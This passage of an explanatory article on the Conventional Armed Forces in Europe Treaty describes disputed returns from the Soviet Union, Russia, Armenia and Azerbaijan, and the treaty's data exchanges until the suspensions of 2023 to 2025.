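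By December 2007, Poland and Romania sat on NATO's committee and received shares of the inspections alongside Germany and the United States. Russia had suspended its participation and sent no new return that month. Germany suggested waiting before dividing up the inspections of Russian sites, but Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey wanted to go ahead. The allies divided them up provisionally, using Russia's data from the previous year. They kept meeting their obligations to Russia until November 2011, when, according to NATO, they stopped meeting some of them. They continued to meet their obligations to the treaty's other members.

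## What happened when returns were disputed, incomplete or over the limits?

The members began disputing the first returns twenty months before inspections could start. Within days of the exchange in the Hofburg, Western officials suspected that the Soviet Union had left out tens of thousands of weapons. Later disputes concerned weapons that the Russian military had secretly given to Armenia, equipment held by separatists, vehicles listed under the wrong heading, and Azerbaijan's openly declared holdings above its limits.

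Because the Joint Consultative Group decided by consensus, the other members could not force a state to correct its return. They had the most leverage in 1991, when the United States could still withhold ratification of the treaty.

### The gap in the Soviet figures

The Soviet return of November 1990 listed 20,694 tanks, 29,348 armoured combat vehicles, 13,828 artillery pieces, 6,445 combat aircraft and 1,330 attack helicopters, or 71,645 items in all. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials told President George H. W. Bush that the return was 20,000 to 40,000 items short. They estimated that the missing items included 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, 12,000 armoured vehicles, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 combat aircraft. These figures total 33,000 to 38,000, so the lower end of the 20,000 to 40,000 range probably comes from a different estimate.

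The Soviet return also listed fewer than 1,000 objects of verification, the units open to inspection. About 1,500 had been expected, and in early October the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had informally told other delegates to expect 1,600. The shortfall meant at least 100 fewer inspections in the first 120 days.

The Federation of American Scientists contrasts the return with data that it says all the states gave the negotiating teams in July 1988. That is too early for the handover, because *The CFE Treaty* (Lowenthal, 1992), a study for the US Congress, dates the mandate for the talks to January 1989 and their opening to March 1989. July 1988 is more likely the date that the figures described. An American intelligence official later testified that US estimates and Soviet figures had roughly matched as of mid-1988.

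Soviet withdrawals from Eastern Europe began after that summer, so much of the difference between the 1988 and 1990 figures was to be expected. A better test of the return was how much equipment remained in the area in November 1990.

### Equipment moved beyond the Urals

Soviet diplomats in Vienna replied that the missing equipment had left the treaty area before the signing. They said that since 1989 the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and had sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. Much of the equipment had come from combat support units, which were no longer listed as objects of verification because they held nothing that the treaty limited.

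The diplomats added that none of this should have been a surprise. General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had described many of the moves at a Pentagon press conference in early October. On 13 October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had sent the US Secretary of State, James Baker, a letter with numbers by category.

The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), delivered to the Joint Consultative Group on 14 June, has fuller figures for the period from January 1989 to the treaty's signing.

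| | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved beyond the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
| Of these, given to units in the east | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 |
| Put into storage | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 |
| Used for replacement and repair | none listed | none listed | 7,000 |

Each column adds up, and the three totals together come to 57,300 items. But the number of tanks is twice the 8,000 that the diplomats had reportedly given in November. Their figure matches only the tanks that went to units in the east, so they may have left out the ones in storage.

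The move greatly reduced what the Soviet army had to destroy. If the 16,400 tanks had stayed, it would have had to eliminate about 23,900 instead of 7,544. Lowenthal reports that removals of all kinds cut the Soviet Union's total obligation from 74,000 items in January 1990 to 18,840.

The treaty did not forbid such moves before signature. In March 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the stockpiling was "not illegal under the treaty", though it put a potentially threatening reserve just outside the treaty area (Hansard 1991). The United States had also moved tanks out of Europe before signing. According to Lowenthal, it had sent 700 to Egypt, sold 200 to Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, and sent about 616 to its own forces in the Gulf. It promised to count the transfers for its Gulf operation toward its reductions.

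### How reliable were the American estimates?

Because moves before the signing were legal, the dispute depended on where the equipment had been on 19 November 1990. Richard Kerr, deputy director of the CIA, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1991 that his analysts could not determine this. "We essentially lost our place," he said. The analysts had built their database over a long period in which Soviet forces changed little. They managed to follow the withdrawals of 1989, but in 1990 the equipment moved so fast that they could not identify all the units it was leaving.

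This kind of error would have made the American estimate too high, because an analyst who did not know that a regiment had sent its tanks away would have kept counting them.

By mid-1991 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of undeclared Soviet equipment from 35,000–40,000 items to about 18,000, equal to a quarter of what the Soviet Union had declared. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed these figures that November in its report on the treaty, in additional views by a critic of the Soviet data. The critic described the evidence as conclusive for about 4,000 of the items, less than 6 per cent of the declared total.

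Even the evidence for the smaller number was mixed. Doug MacEachin, who headed the intelligence agencies' arms control staff, told the senators about 800 to 1,000 undeclared items that had reached depots beyond the Urals about a month after the signing. Nobody could prove where they had been when the treaty was signed. Analysts had also seen about 800 undeclared items being destroyed in the treaty area after the signing. The Soviet government said it had destroyed 10,900 items before that date, but MacEachin believed it had counted some of them as destroyed before the work was finished.

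The chief American negotiator, James Woolsey, testified that the Soviet Union had also failed to declare about 1,000 aircraft. The United States raised this in the Joint Consultative Group, and the Soviet Union added between 100 and 200 aircraft to its figure, which left about 800 in dispute.

Kerr's best judgement was that the Soviet figures described what the army intended to have in the area by the time the treaty took effect. If so, the return was a forecast. It was still false for the date it was supposed to describe, and each omitted item reduced the number the Soviet Union had to destroy.

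The critic in the Senate report called the return deliberate fraud and wanted to calculate the Soviet reductions from American intelligence. That would have added 18,000 items to the Soviet obligation of 19,670, nearly doubling it. But the American estimate had just fallen by half, and the treaty based each state's reductions on its own declaration. The committee proposed a milder condition, requiring the US government to keep seeking clarification and to seek further reductions if the President found that a state had held more than it declared. The Senate approved the treaty by 90 votes to 4 on 25 November 1991.

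Lowenthal reports that on 24 December Bush told Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty by under-reporting its equipment and failing to report all its objects of verification. The Soviet Union broke up within days. Apart from the added aircraft and other slight corrections, its figures remained the basis for the reductions.

The exchange had exposed the problem by giving analysts an official figure to compare with their own, but neither the return nor American intelligence was precise enough to determine the size of the gap.

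### Army units transferred to the navy

Other governments could see a second problem in the Soviet data books, without relying on intelligence sources. The Soviet high command had placed three army divisions under the naval infantry and set up new coastal defence forces. It argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, so their equipment was exempt from the ceilings and inspections. It also classed the troop carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment.

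| Holder | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The table follows the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The Federation of American Scientists lists 1,791 carriers for the rocket forces, but Lowenthal gives about 1,700, so 1,791 is probably a misprint. The Soviet return also left out 18 light tanks of the civil defence forces, and Soviet diplomats never explained why.

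The naval units held 3,738 items, about 5 per cent of the declared total. The argument for exempting them was a bigger worry than the number of items, because any government could have used it to take an army division out of the count by giving it a naval commander. Hogg told Parliament that Britain and its allies did not accept the claim. Lowenthal cites press reports that former Warsaw Pact members also sided with the United States.

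### The settlement of June 1991

Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the naval question was settled. He also reportedly told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the dispute would prevent the summit planned for June in Moscow.

Lowenthal traces the bargaining through press reports. In January 1991 Foreign Minister Alexander Bessmertnykh offered to seek no further exemptions if the United States accepted this one, and Baker refused. In the spring the Soviet side proposed moving the coastal defence weapons beyond the Urals but not counting the naval infantry's. Bush accepted the first half but asked the Soviet side to withdraw as many other weapons as the naval infantry had. Moiseyev then offered to respect the limits if the Soviet side could keep more equipment in active units, including about 750 armoured vehicles, and the United States refused. On 1 June Bush announced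 an agreement.

The Soviet government set out its side of the agreement in two statements on 14 June. In the legally binding one, it promised to count the naval equipment under its overall maximums and to reduce its holdings by a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, the same numbers that the naval units held.

For tanks, this had the same effect as counting the naval units from the start. The Soviet Union had declared 20,694 tanks and held another 933 in naval units, for a total of 21,627. To reach its maximum of 13,150, it had to remove 8,477, which is the original 7,544 plus 933. It could keep the tanks in the naval units and cut others instead.

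The Soviet government also got concessions. It could move about half of the extra tanks, artillery and coastal defence vehicles out of the treaty area, as long as it destroyed or converted an equal number of items outside the area. It could meet part of its obligation by modifying 753 MT-LB carriers into look-alikes. The rocket forces' carriers stayed outside the limits. The naval units were subject only to challenge inspections, which a host could refuse.

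The Soviet government accepted that, in future, all equipment limited by the treaty and located on land in the treaty area would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty or the government's own statements provided otherwise. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American government commentary, treaty members could take disputes about these promises to the Joint Consultative Group even though the promises were not part of the treaty.

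In its other statement, the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved there. It also promised to tell the other members where the stored equipment was and not to store it in sets ready for whole units to use. According to the British account of that day's conference (Hansard, 1991), the signatories agreed that they now had a satisfactory basis for ratification. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

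### How far Russia and Ukraine kept the promises

The reductions took much longer than planned. Russia and Ukraine inherited the naval promise but spent years arguing over how to divide the Black Sea Fleet, and FAS reports that neither destroyed any of the fleet's naval infantry or coastal defence weapons in the meantime. They agreed on a division in 1997. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* report for 2001 records that Russia finished its share of the reductions in March 2000.

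Ukraine was still obliged to destroy close to 160 tanks, some 370 armoured combat vehicles and over 150 artillery pieces. It argued that it did not have to, because its forces, including the naval ones, were already within its overall limits. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011), which reviewed 2010, reported that the obligation was still open.

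Russia was also slow to destroy or convert equipment beyond the Urals, where other members had no right to inspect. FAS describes little activity in 1992 and 1993 and quotes the "serious concern" about the pace of the work and the proof of it in an American report to Congress of January 1995. At the 1996 review conference the members extended the deadline to 2000 and allowed Russia to make up for a shortfall of up to 2,300 tanks by destroying extra armoured vehicles. By February 2001 Russia had reported almost 5,000 tanks destroyed or converted, along with more than 1,500 extra armoured vehicles. It later reported almost 300 more tanks, which left a shortfall of fewer than 800.

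### Russian weapons in Armenia

The Russian military's secret arms deliveries to Armenia became public in Moscow. The Jamestown Foundation's *Officials Say Russian Armor Illegally Transferred to Armenia* reports that on 13 February 1997 General Lev Rokhlin accused the former defence minister, Pavel Grachev, of responsibility for them. Rokhlin chaired the defence committee of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. He said 84 T-72 tanks and 50 BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles had gone to Armenia in 1995 and 1996 without the approval of the president or the government. Aman Tuleyev, the minister for relations with other former Soviet states, backed him the next day.

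A Russian newspaper reported that inspectors sent by the new defence minister, Igor Rodionov, had found "a colossal shortage" of arms at depots in the Caucasus. In March, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Tuleyev circulated a letter in which Rodionov confirmed the charges, and the chief military prosecutor opened a case. In April Rokhlin gave the Duma a longer list in closed session. The foundation says the list included 18 Grad rocket launchers, a type that counted as artillery under the treaty.

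According to Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*, an article on a June 1998 American report to Congress, the Russian investigation counted 84 tanks, 50 armoured combat vehicles and 116 artillery pieces. Neither country had reported them in its treaty data.

Armenia was required to send change notifications as its units received the weapons from Russia, and both countries should have shown the transfer in their December holdings and yearly totals. If the weapons came from depots, Russia probably had no notifications to send before December.

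Armenia could not have avoided the change notifications by spreading the tanks across its units. Even if it already held its limit of 220 tanks, it could have received at most 21 in a year while keeping every unit's gain below the 10 per cent threshold. Rokhlin's 84 tanks arrived over two years, which was too many to stay within that.

Armenia's foreign ministry and the Russian ambassador in Yerevan both denied the charges. The ambassador said the weapons were for Russian forces based in Armenia. In that case, Russia should have listed the weapons in its own return, with Armenia as the host country.

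*Letter dated 3 March 1997 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (Abelian, 1997) forwarded a statement by the Armenian foreign ministry to the United Nations. The ministry called Tuleyev's information unofficial and unconfirmed, and accused Azerbaijan of buying 100 tanks and 18 combat aircraft without notifying the other members. Rodionov's letter, which came about two weeks later, is stronger evidence than the denials because he was confirming misconduct in his own ministry. In Asbarez's *Azerbaijan Violates Treaty*, an Armenian official was still denying the transfers, saying that inquiries by the Duma and the US Senate had not confirmed them.

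On 11 April the Duma passed a resolution asking the prosecutor general to investigate. The Jamestown Foundation called it "toothless" because it was only advisory and Armenia's supporters had weakened its wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*, the US Senate demanded a report by August on whether Armenia had let Russian arms pass through its territory to the separatists in Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan.

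Armenia said it had since reduced all its excess equipment, but according to Boese, it had not followed the treaty's verifiable procedures. The U.S. State Department wrote in its report for 2001 that Russia "may have failed" to send the required notifications of the transfers, and it still listed the matter as unresolved in its report for 2010.

The returns could not have exposed the transfers if both governments left out the same weapons. The matching notices that Russia promised in 1996 also depend on both governments being honest. Other members learned of the deliveries only because a Russian general and two ministers accused their own military.

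### Weapons outside government control

Wars in the former Soviet republics left some equipment with forces that no member acknowledged as its own, so no member listed it in its returns.

The other members could still estimate how much equipment was missing. In 1992 the eight successor states had agreed that together they would reduce at least as much equipment as the Soviet Union would have had to. According to Boese, the American government added up their declarations and found the total about 2,100 items short, roughly a tenth of the Soviet obligation. Unclaimed equipment was an important cause, but some of the shortfall came from states that had declared too little. Azerbaijan, for example, never declared any obligation, although it acknowledged receiving weapons from Russia and Ukraine that would have required it to destroy at least 1,000 items.

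The comparison with the Soviet return showed that equipment was missing but not where it was or who had it. Azerbaijan accused Armenia of keeping undeclared weapons in Nagorno-Karabakh. In a 1997 statement in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Armenia said it wanted the members to treat uncontrolled equipment as an operational matter as well as one of implementation.

Moldova had a similar problem in Transnistria, a separatist strip along its eastern border where Russia kept troops. Moldova could not count or destroy weapons there because it did not control the territory. By the end of 2001, Russia had removed or destroyed all the limited equipment it had declared there, as it had promised. In October 2009 the Moldovan ambassador told the Joint Consultative Group that the withdrawal should also cover limited equipment transferred to the Transnistrian authorities.

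In 1997 the US Senate began requiring a yearly report on uncontrolled equipment held by secessionist and paramilitary groups. The successor states had still not met their joint obligation by the end of 2010. The State Department doubted that Armenia and Azerbaijan would make much progress on their main disputes before settling the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh.

### Disputes over what counted

A state could also lower its total by reporting equipment in a category that did not count toward its limits. Much of the public evidence for this comes from the American government's annual reports to Congress. These reports call for some caution, because the United States was judging its rivals and regularly found itself in full compliance, but many of the findings use the accused state's own data. The United States found Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia and Azerbaijan out of compliance in June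 1998, and again for 2010.

A state could leave a troop carrier out of its count by classifying it as an ambulance. Russia left out more than 180 vehicles in this way in July 1997. In 2000 Ukraine reclassified about 150, and one of its representatives said this was a way to deal with vehicles that would otherwise have been surplus. The United States asked whether combat units were using these vehicles as troop carriers. Ukraine said in May 2001 that none were, and in August it began to report how many ambulances certain units had, which the 1990 rules did not require. The United States then dropped the complaint.

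Russia and the United States did not resolve their dispute over look-alikes. Russia refused to declare the look-alike version of the MT-LBu (a larger relative of the MT-LB) or an engineering vehicle that resembled an infantry fighting vehicle. The United States believed that Armenia was also not declaring some of its MT-LBu look-alikes.

In 2001 Russia was using two new versions of the MT-LB in Chechnya, the Berkut and the Kondor, which were not on the treaty's list of types. The State Department judged that a Berkut with a heavy machine gun and room for a squad would count as a troop carrier, and that a Kondor with a 30-millimetre cannon would count as an infantry fighting vehicle. Russia could claim the exemption for research and development by saying it was still testing them.

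Some exclusions were visible in the returns. In its data for 1 January 2000, Russia left out almost 200 tanks and over 250 armoured vehicles at two repair plants, with a note calling them "non-combat capable", a category the treaty did not have. American officials added these to Russia's totals, along with equipment that Russia had temporarily brought in from beyond the Urals for the war in Chechnya, and concluded that Russia was about 600 tanks and 500 artillery pieces over its limits for active units. Over the next two years, Russia reduced the number of excluded tanks at the plants to just over ten.

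The export exemption raised similar doubts. Ukraine listed nothing as awaiting export in 1992 and more than 700 items in 1997. The American government did not think Ukraine was using them to modernise its army. It was more suspicious of Belarus, which listed almost 300 tanks as awaiting export in 1996 and then swapped almost 150 of them for tanks in its active units.

In one case, Russia notified the other members that some artillery had left the treaty area, but in mid-January 2001 an inspection team found it still there. The guns seem to have left later.

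Russia drew the boundaries of its inspection sites according to which unit controlled an area. The United States argued that a site was a place with physical boundaries, and that Russia's approach kept inspectors out of parts of it. Only Belarus agreed with Russia, and the Joint Consultative Group never settled the question.

### Azerbaijan's declared excess

Azerbaijan reported holdings that violated its treaty limits. The 1992 division of the Soviet allowance allowed it 220 tanks, 220 armoured combat vehicles and 285 artillery pieces, the same as Armenia. The table shows how far its returns exceeded these limits. The first row comes from the Armenian statement of 1997, the second from Boese, the next two from the US Mission to the OSCE and the last from the State Department.

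| Date of the figures | Tanks over | Armoured combat vehicles over | Artillery over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1997 | 65 | 565 | 51 |
| 1 January 1998 | 316 items in all | | |
| 1 January 2008 | 99 | none reported | 64 |
| 1 January 2009 | 161 | none reported | 119 |
| 1 January 2010 | over 160 | none reported | about 140 |

At the start of 2009, Azerbaijan had 73 per cent more tanks than it was allowed, or about 381 if its limits had not changed. Other countries could learn this without satellites or inspectors. Azerbaijan may have seen little point in hiding tanks in a small country that NATO teams visited several times a year. The government also defended the excess in public, saying that it could not carry out some of its obligations while part of its territory was under foreign occupation.

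Azerbaijan stopped sending notifications of 10 per cent changes and did not report all its objects of verification correctly, so the other members had to wait until December to learn how many weapons it had received. In December 2010 it reported 11 attack helicopters and five combat aircraft that, according to the State Department, had arrived during 2009.

The State Department found Azerbaijan over its limits from November 1995 until the start of 2000, and again from the start of 2007. In the late 1990s Azerbaijan cut its excess from 681 items to 316 within a year. But the second excess grew while the United States and its allies raised the issue in Vienna and in bilateral talks. In October 2010 Belgium, speaking for the European Union, expressed concern about arms exports to Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan answered that it had a right to import arms to prepare for its own defence.

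On 1 January 2008 Ukraine also reported an excess, with 33 more artillery pieces in active units than its limit for one region allowed. The excess fell to nine a year later and to one by 2010. Ukraine could meet the limit by moving guns into storage, but Azerbaijan would have had to give up weapons during an unresolved conflict. Other members were also selling Azerbaijan more weapons. USC Dornsife (2020) estimates that it spent over 10 billion dollars on arms in the previous decade and lists Russia, Turkey, Belarus and Ukraine, all parties to the treaty, among its main suppliers.

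The State Department did not consider any of these violations militarily significant for the United States or NATO, but it thought Azerbaijan's excess and Armenia's unreported weapons might be significant for those two countries. Turan's *Azerbaijan, Armenia in Violation of Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* reports American findings that both were still in violation in 2019. By then Armenia was also over its limit on infantry fighting vehicles, according to Caucasus Watch's *Armenia and Azerbaijan in violation of European Armed Forces Treaty*.

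## What was lost as states stopped sending data?

Russia stopped sending data on 12 December 2007, three days before that year's exchange. This was the largest loss, because Russia was allowed more tanks than any other member and its return was the one most of the others wanted to see. The other members kept exchanging returns for nearly sixteen more years, and for the first four they also sent theirs to Russia. Between November 2023 and December 2025, 26 of the 29 remaining members suspended the treaty too.

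### Russia's suspension and NATO's answer

President Vladimir Putin announced Russia's suspension of the treaty in July 2007, and his government gave the other members 150 days' notice. In a statement on 12 December, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) argued that the treaty no longer suited European conditions or Russia's security. It blamed NATO governments for blocking the 1999 agreement with "farfetched requirements", meaning the withdrawal of Russian troops from Georgia and Moldova.

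The ministry also listed Russia's terms for coming back. It wanted compensation for NATO's enlargement, restraint in basing forces abroad and an end to the flank limits on Russian territory. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which had joined NATO but not the treaty, would have to take part, and the 1999 agreement would have to take effect without conditions.

NATO proposed parallel steps in which its members would move towards ratifying the 1999 agreement as Russia settled the question of its troops in Georgia and Moldova. According to the U.S. State Department, Russian officials discussed the proposal thoroughly but showed no flexibility.

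The two sides also disagreed about whether a member could suspend the treaty at all. The Dutch treaty database holds objections from six governments, most of which argued that the treaty allows withdrawal but has no clause on suspension. Russia replied in July 2008 that the right to withdraw must include the lesser right to suspend. If the objectors were right, Russia still had to submit every return. The US State Department continued to list each missing one as a violation.

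The department's list of data Russia did not send in the three years to November 2010 includes the December returns, the extra flank data and the quarterly figures for the Kushchevskaya depot. Russia also sent no notices of reorganisations or 10 per cent changes. It refused 90 inspections by the United States and its allies, 31 of them in the first eleven months of 2010.

According to Graef, Russia offered total figures for its main types of weapon in place of its returns, as a sign of "good will". Other governments could compare these totals with Russia's national maximums, but not with its limits for the flanks or for active units. They also could not verify the totals, because national totals don't identify sites to inspect and Russia was refusing inspectors anyway.

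### Four exchanges in one direction

In the December 2008 exchange, 27 of the 30 members delivered paper returns. The United States, the other NATO members, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine also gave theirs to Russia, according to the US Mission to the OSCE. By the end of 2010, Russia had received its partners' data in four successive exchanges without sending any of its own.

NATO governments put up with this partly because they were arguing that the treaty remained in force for Russia, and withholding their own returns would have weakened that argument. They also hoped to negotiate, and in 2010 the treaty's members and the six NATO countries outside it began talks in Vienna on a framework for a new agreement. That November NATO's leaders warned that the one-sided arrangement "cannot continue indefinitely".

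*Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx 2012), written by a coordinator of related negotiations at the OSCE, reports that the talks broke down on 14 May 2011. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* reports that Russia refused to accept the principle that foreign troops need the host country's consent, or to resume complying with the 1990 treaty.

### Withholding data from one member

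On 22 November 2011, three weeks before the next exchange, the United States told the Joint Consultative Group that it would no longer give Russia its annual data or notifications, or accept Russian inspections. It promised to keep to the treaty's ceilings and continue exchanging data with the other parties. Army Technology reported that Britain and 14 other NATO countries were doing the same. Moldova, which had Russian troops on its territory against its wishes, followed on 13 December.

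Russia could still have obtained the data after the cut-off, because three of the remaining recipients, Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, were its allies. Any of them could have passed on a copy, and the state that supplied it would have had no way of knowing. NATO members could not simply stop sending returns to these three, because they were still sending their own and were entitled to receive those of other states.

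Just Security's 2023 analysis *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE* reports long-standing suspicions that Belarus gave Russia all the data it received, but offers no proof. Even so, NATO governments had to assume that anything they sent to Belarus might reach Russia.

Russia said it did not need the data. In TASS's *Russia calm about U.S. CFE move*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in December 2011 that the decision had "absolutely no meaning for us", because Russia received enough information through the Vienna Document and another yearly OSCE exchange. He had every reason to play down the loss, but later events support him in one respect, since the cut-off did not bring Russia back to its obligations. Britain had told the Dutch government it hoped for that result, and in 2023 the United States acknowledged in its own note that such countermeasures had not persuaded Russia.

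The cut-off ended an unequal arrangement, but it was weak leverage because Russia could still get part of the data legally and possibly the rest from its allies.

### From Vienna to Warsaw

Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group for more than seven years after it stopped sending data, and NATO members used the meetings to protest whenever Russia refused an inspection. Russia stopped attending on 10 March 2015, a year after annexing Crimea. World Politics Review's *After Russia's Exit, Time for West to Close the Book* describes the effects as mostly symbolic. In practice, the other members lost the only place where they could regularly question Russia about its forces under the treaty. Belarus came to represent Russian interests in the group, according to Rosa Hernández's *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty* (2023).

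Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made this a security problem for the NATO allies. Belarus was helping the Russian forces, but the allies still had to send it their data. In June 2022 Belarus announced that it was ready to resume inspections, which could have brought Belarusian officers to bases in Poland. Refusing the inspections would have raised legal difficulties.

The Czech Republic suspended its obligations to Belarus that August, according to Belarusian lawmakers cited by Graef. Poland halted inspections and data exchange with Belarus in March 2023. In October Belarus suspended the treaty with respect to those two countries but promised to keep fulfilling it towards the other parties.

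Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023. It again cited NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the 1999 agreement, and this time also cited weapons transfers, presumably those to Ukraine. It called Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's application the "last straw". The withdrawal took effect on 7 November, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary.

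NATO said its members could not go on observing a treaty that Russia did not. Just Security doubts that this was decisive, because the allies had done so since 2007. It argues that the deciding factor was Belarus, since suspending the whole treaty let NATO members stop giving Belarus data without breaking the law. Germany's note gives another reason, that Russia's final departure had made Germany's remaining obligations largely one-sided. The two explanations are compatible, but only the Belarusian problem was clearly new.

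### Who is still bound

Governments gave notice of suspension in stages. The table follows the Dutch treaty database as it stood in late August 2026.

| Notice of suspension | States |
|---|---|
| November and December 2023 | 18 NATO members and Georgia |
| April to July 2024 | Türkiye, Hungary, Poland, Moldova, Belarus, Spain |
| December 2025 | Kazakhstan |
| None recorded | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Ukraine |

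Belarus's entry is for its suspension of the whole treaty in June 2024, which came eight months after its partial one.

The American suspension took effect on 7 December 2023, before the annual return was due on 15 December. Canada's and Belgium's suspensions took effect in February 2024 and Germany's in April, so those three states still formally owed the return.

Many of the notes rely on the rule of international law that a fundamental change of circumstances can justify suspending a treaty. Germany, Denmark and Iceland also gave 150 days' notice, the period the treaty sets for withdrawal. Russia had also given 150 days' notice in 2007, when several NATO governments objected that the treaty contained no right to suspend. A war of aggression is a stronger reason to suspend than a stalled ratification, but both sides ended up treating suspension as something a member could declare for itself.

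All 29 states remain parties. Several, including the United States and France, wrote that they had suspended the treaty rather than withdrawn so that it could resume. Poland, however, did not rule out withdrawing.

When everyone took part, each of the 30 members gave its return to the 29 others, for a total of 870 deliveries. The three states with no recorded suspension would make six deliveries among themselves. Ukraine stopped applying the treaty in practice when the invasion began. In September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky also suspended the 1996 flank agreement by decree, according to Antena 3's *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996*. That agreement contained Ukraine's special limits and reporting duty for the Odessa region.

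This leaves Armenia and Azerbaijan, each of which would owe the other one return. The Dutch database records legal notices, not deliveries, so it does not show whether they still exchange returns. Both countries had long records of violations, and Azerbaijan had openly exceeded its limits for years, so the legal duty alone is poor evidence that the exchange continues.

Some NATO members said in 2023 that they would continue parts of the system voluntarily. Germany intended to stay within its national ceilings and offered to share data with interested European countries. Others planned inspections outside the treaty to keep their teams in practice. These measures could preserve skills and habits among friendly governments, but would provide no information about Russian or Belarusian forces.

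### What the Vienna Document could replace

The Vienna Document was the obvious substitute, and Ryabkov said in 2011 that it was enough for Russia. Its members exchange data every December, often on the same days as the CFE exchange. In 2008, 44 states did so on paper, including Russia, which withheld its CFE return.

| | CFE Treaty | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 57, the whole OSCE |
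| Status | Legally binding | Politically binding |
| Ceilings on weapons | Yes | No |
| Yearly data | Holdings by unit, type and site | Forces and major weapons, in much less detail |
| Reports during the year | Reorganisations and changes of 10 per cent | Larger exercises, normally from 9,000 troops |
| Inspections | Quotas based on the number of objects | A small number |

Von Arx insists that neither agreement could replace the other. The Vienna Document's rule on announcing exercises was also outdated. Its members set the threshold at 9,000 troops in 1992, when armies still planned around divisions. By 2011 armies were organising operations around brigades and task forces of 3,000 to 5,000 troops, so a government could hold a substantial exercise without announcing it.

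Other states could see some of the omissions in Russia's Vienna Document data but had little power to correct them. For example, every other country that owned the BRM-1K, a Soviet-designed armoured vehicle, declared it as an infantry fighting vehicle, but Russia did not list it at all.

The war in Georgia in August 2008 shows how well other sources could replace the treaty data. Russia sent forces into the country and kept a large part of them in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions. Under the treaty, Russia would have had to announce a permanent move in advance and then list the weapons at their new bases. Instead, the State Department had to rely on Russian press reports and on data that Russia supplied for 1 January 2010 in the OSCE's global exchange of military information. It concluded that the equipment had "almost certainly" come from two units on the Russian flank, but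 it did so well over a year after the war and without on-site inspections.

In February 2022, the month it invaded Ukraine, Russia told the other OSCE members that it would no longer take part in Vienna Document inspections, citing Covid-19. It then withheld its data from that December's exchange. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023), Russia's envoy blamed the Czech Republic for suspending its own commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine for refusing to take part in the 2023 exchange.

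Arms Control Today's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) dates the envoy's letter to 16 January 2022. He was responding to events around the 2023 exchange, so he almost certainly sent it a year later. Russia has not formally renounced the Vienna Document. Because the commitment is only political, Russia could stop reporting without having to withdraw.

### What governments lost

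The number of inspections gives a rough measure of what remained after 2007. In the first eleven months of 2010, NATO members carried out 26 inspections in Ukraine (five of them under bilateral agreements that used the treaty's procedures), ten in Belarus, five in Armenia and four in Azerbaijan. Belarus let other countries pay for visits above its quota. The suspensions of 2023 and 2024 removed the treaty basis for such visits. Rosa Hernández points out that losing the treaty meant losing verifiable information about the forces of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Moldova.

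She told Time in 2023 that the wider collapse of arms control agreements was a "complete and utter setback" for military transparency in Europe. In 2011, the State Department saw no military threat to NATO from Russia's suspension, but warned that it was eroding the entire system. Smaller countries had more to lose than the largest powers, which could rely on their satellites.

Governments also lost information they could use publicly. Releasing a satellite image may reveal what a country's sensors can do, but releasing a declaration or an inspection report does not. According to Just Security, the Vienna Document let governments draw attention to Russia's build-up before the invasion without compromising their intelligence sources.

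The National Interest's *Remember the CFE Treaty?* goes further, arguing that under a working treaty Russia would have had to give detailed notice of its deployments near Ukraine, and that Ukraine and NATO members could have inspected them. The claim about notice is doubtful, because the 1990 rules did not cover temporary moves for exercises, although Russia did report some temporary deployments on the flank before 2007. Inspections would have been more useful, because inspectors could have made the hosts at an empty barracks say where its tanks were. Russia could still have kept the inspectors out of the area where the tanks had gathered.

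Skilled verification staff are harder to replace than data tables. According to Just Security, some national verification units had only a handful of people by 2023, and the suspension was likely to shrink them further.

The public lost information too. As of September 2023, the U.S. State Department had still not published its yearly compliance report for 2022. The department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers the treaty in a section that begins on page 50 of 51.

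### Had the data lost their use?

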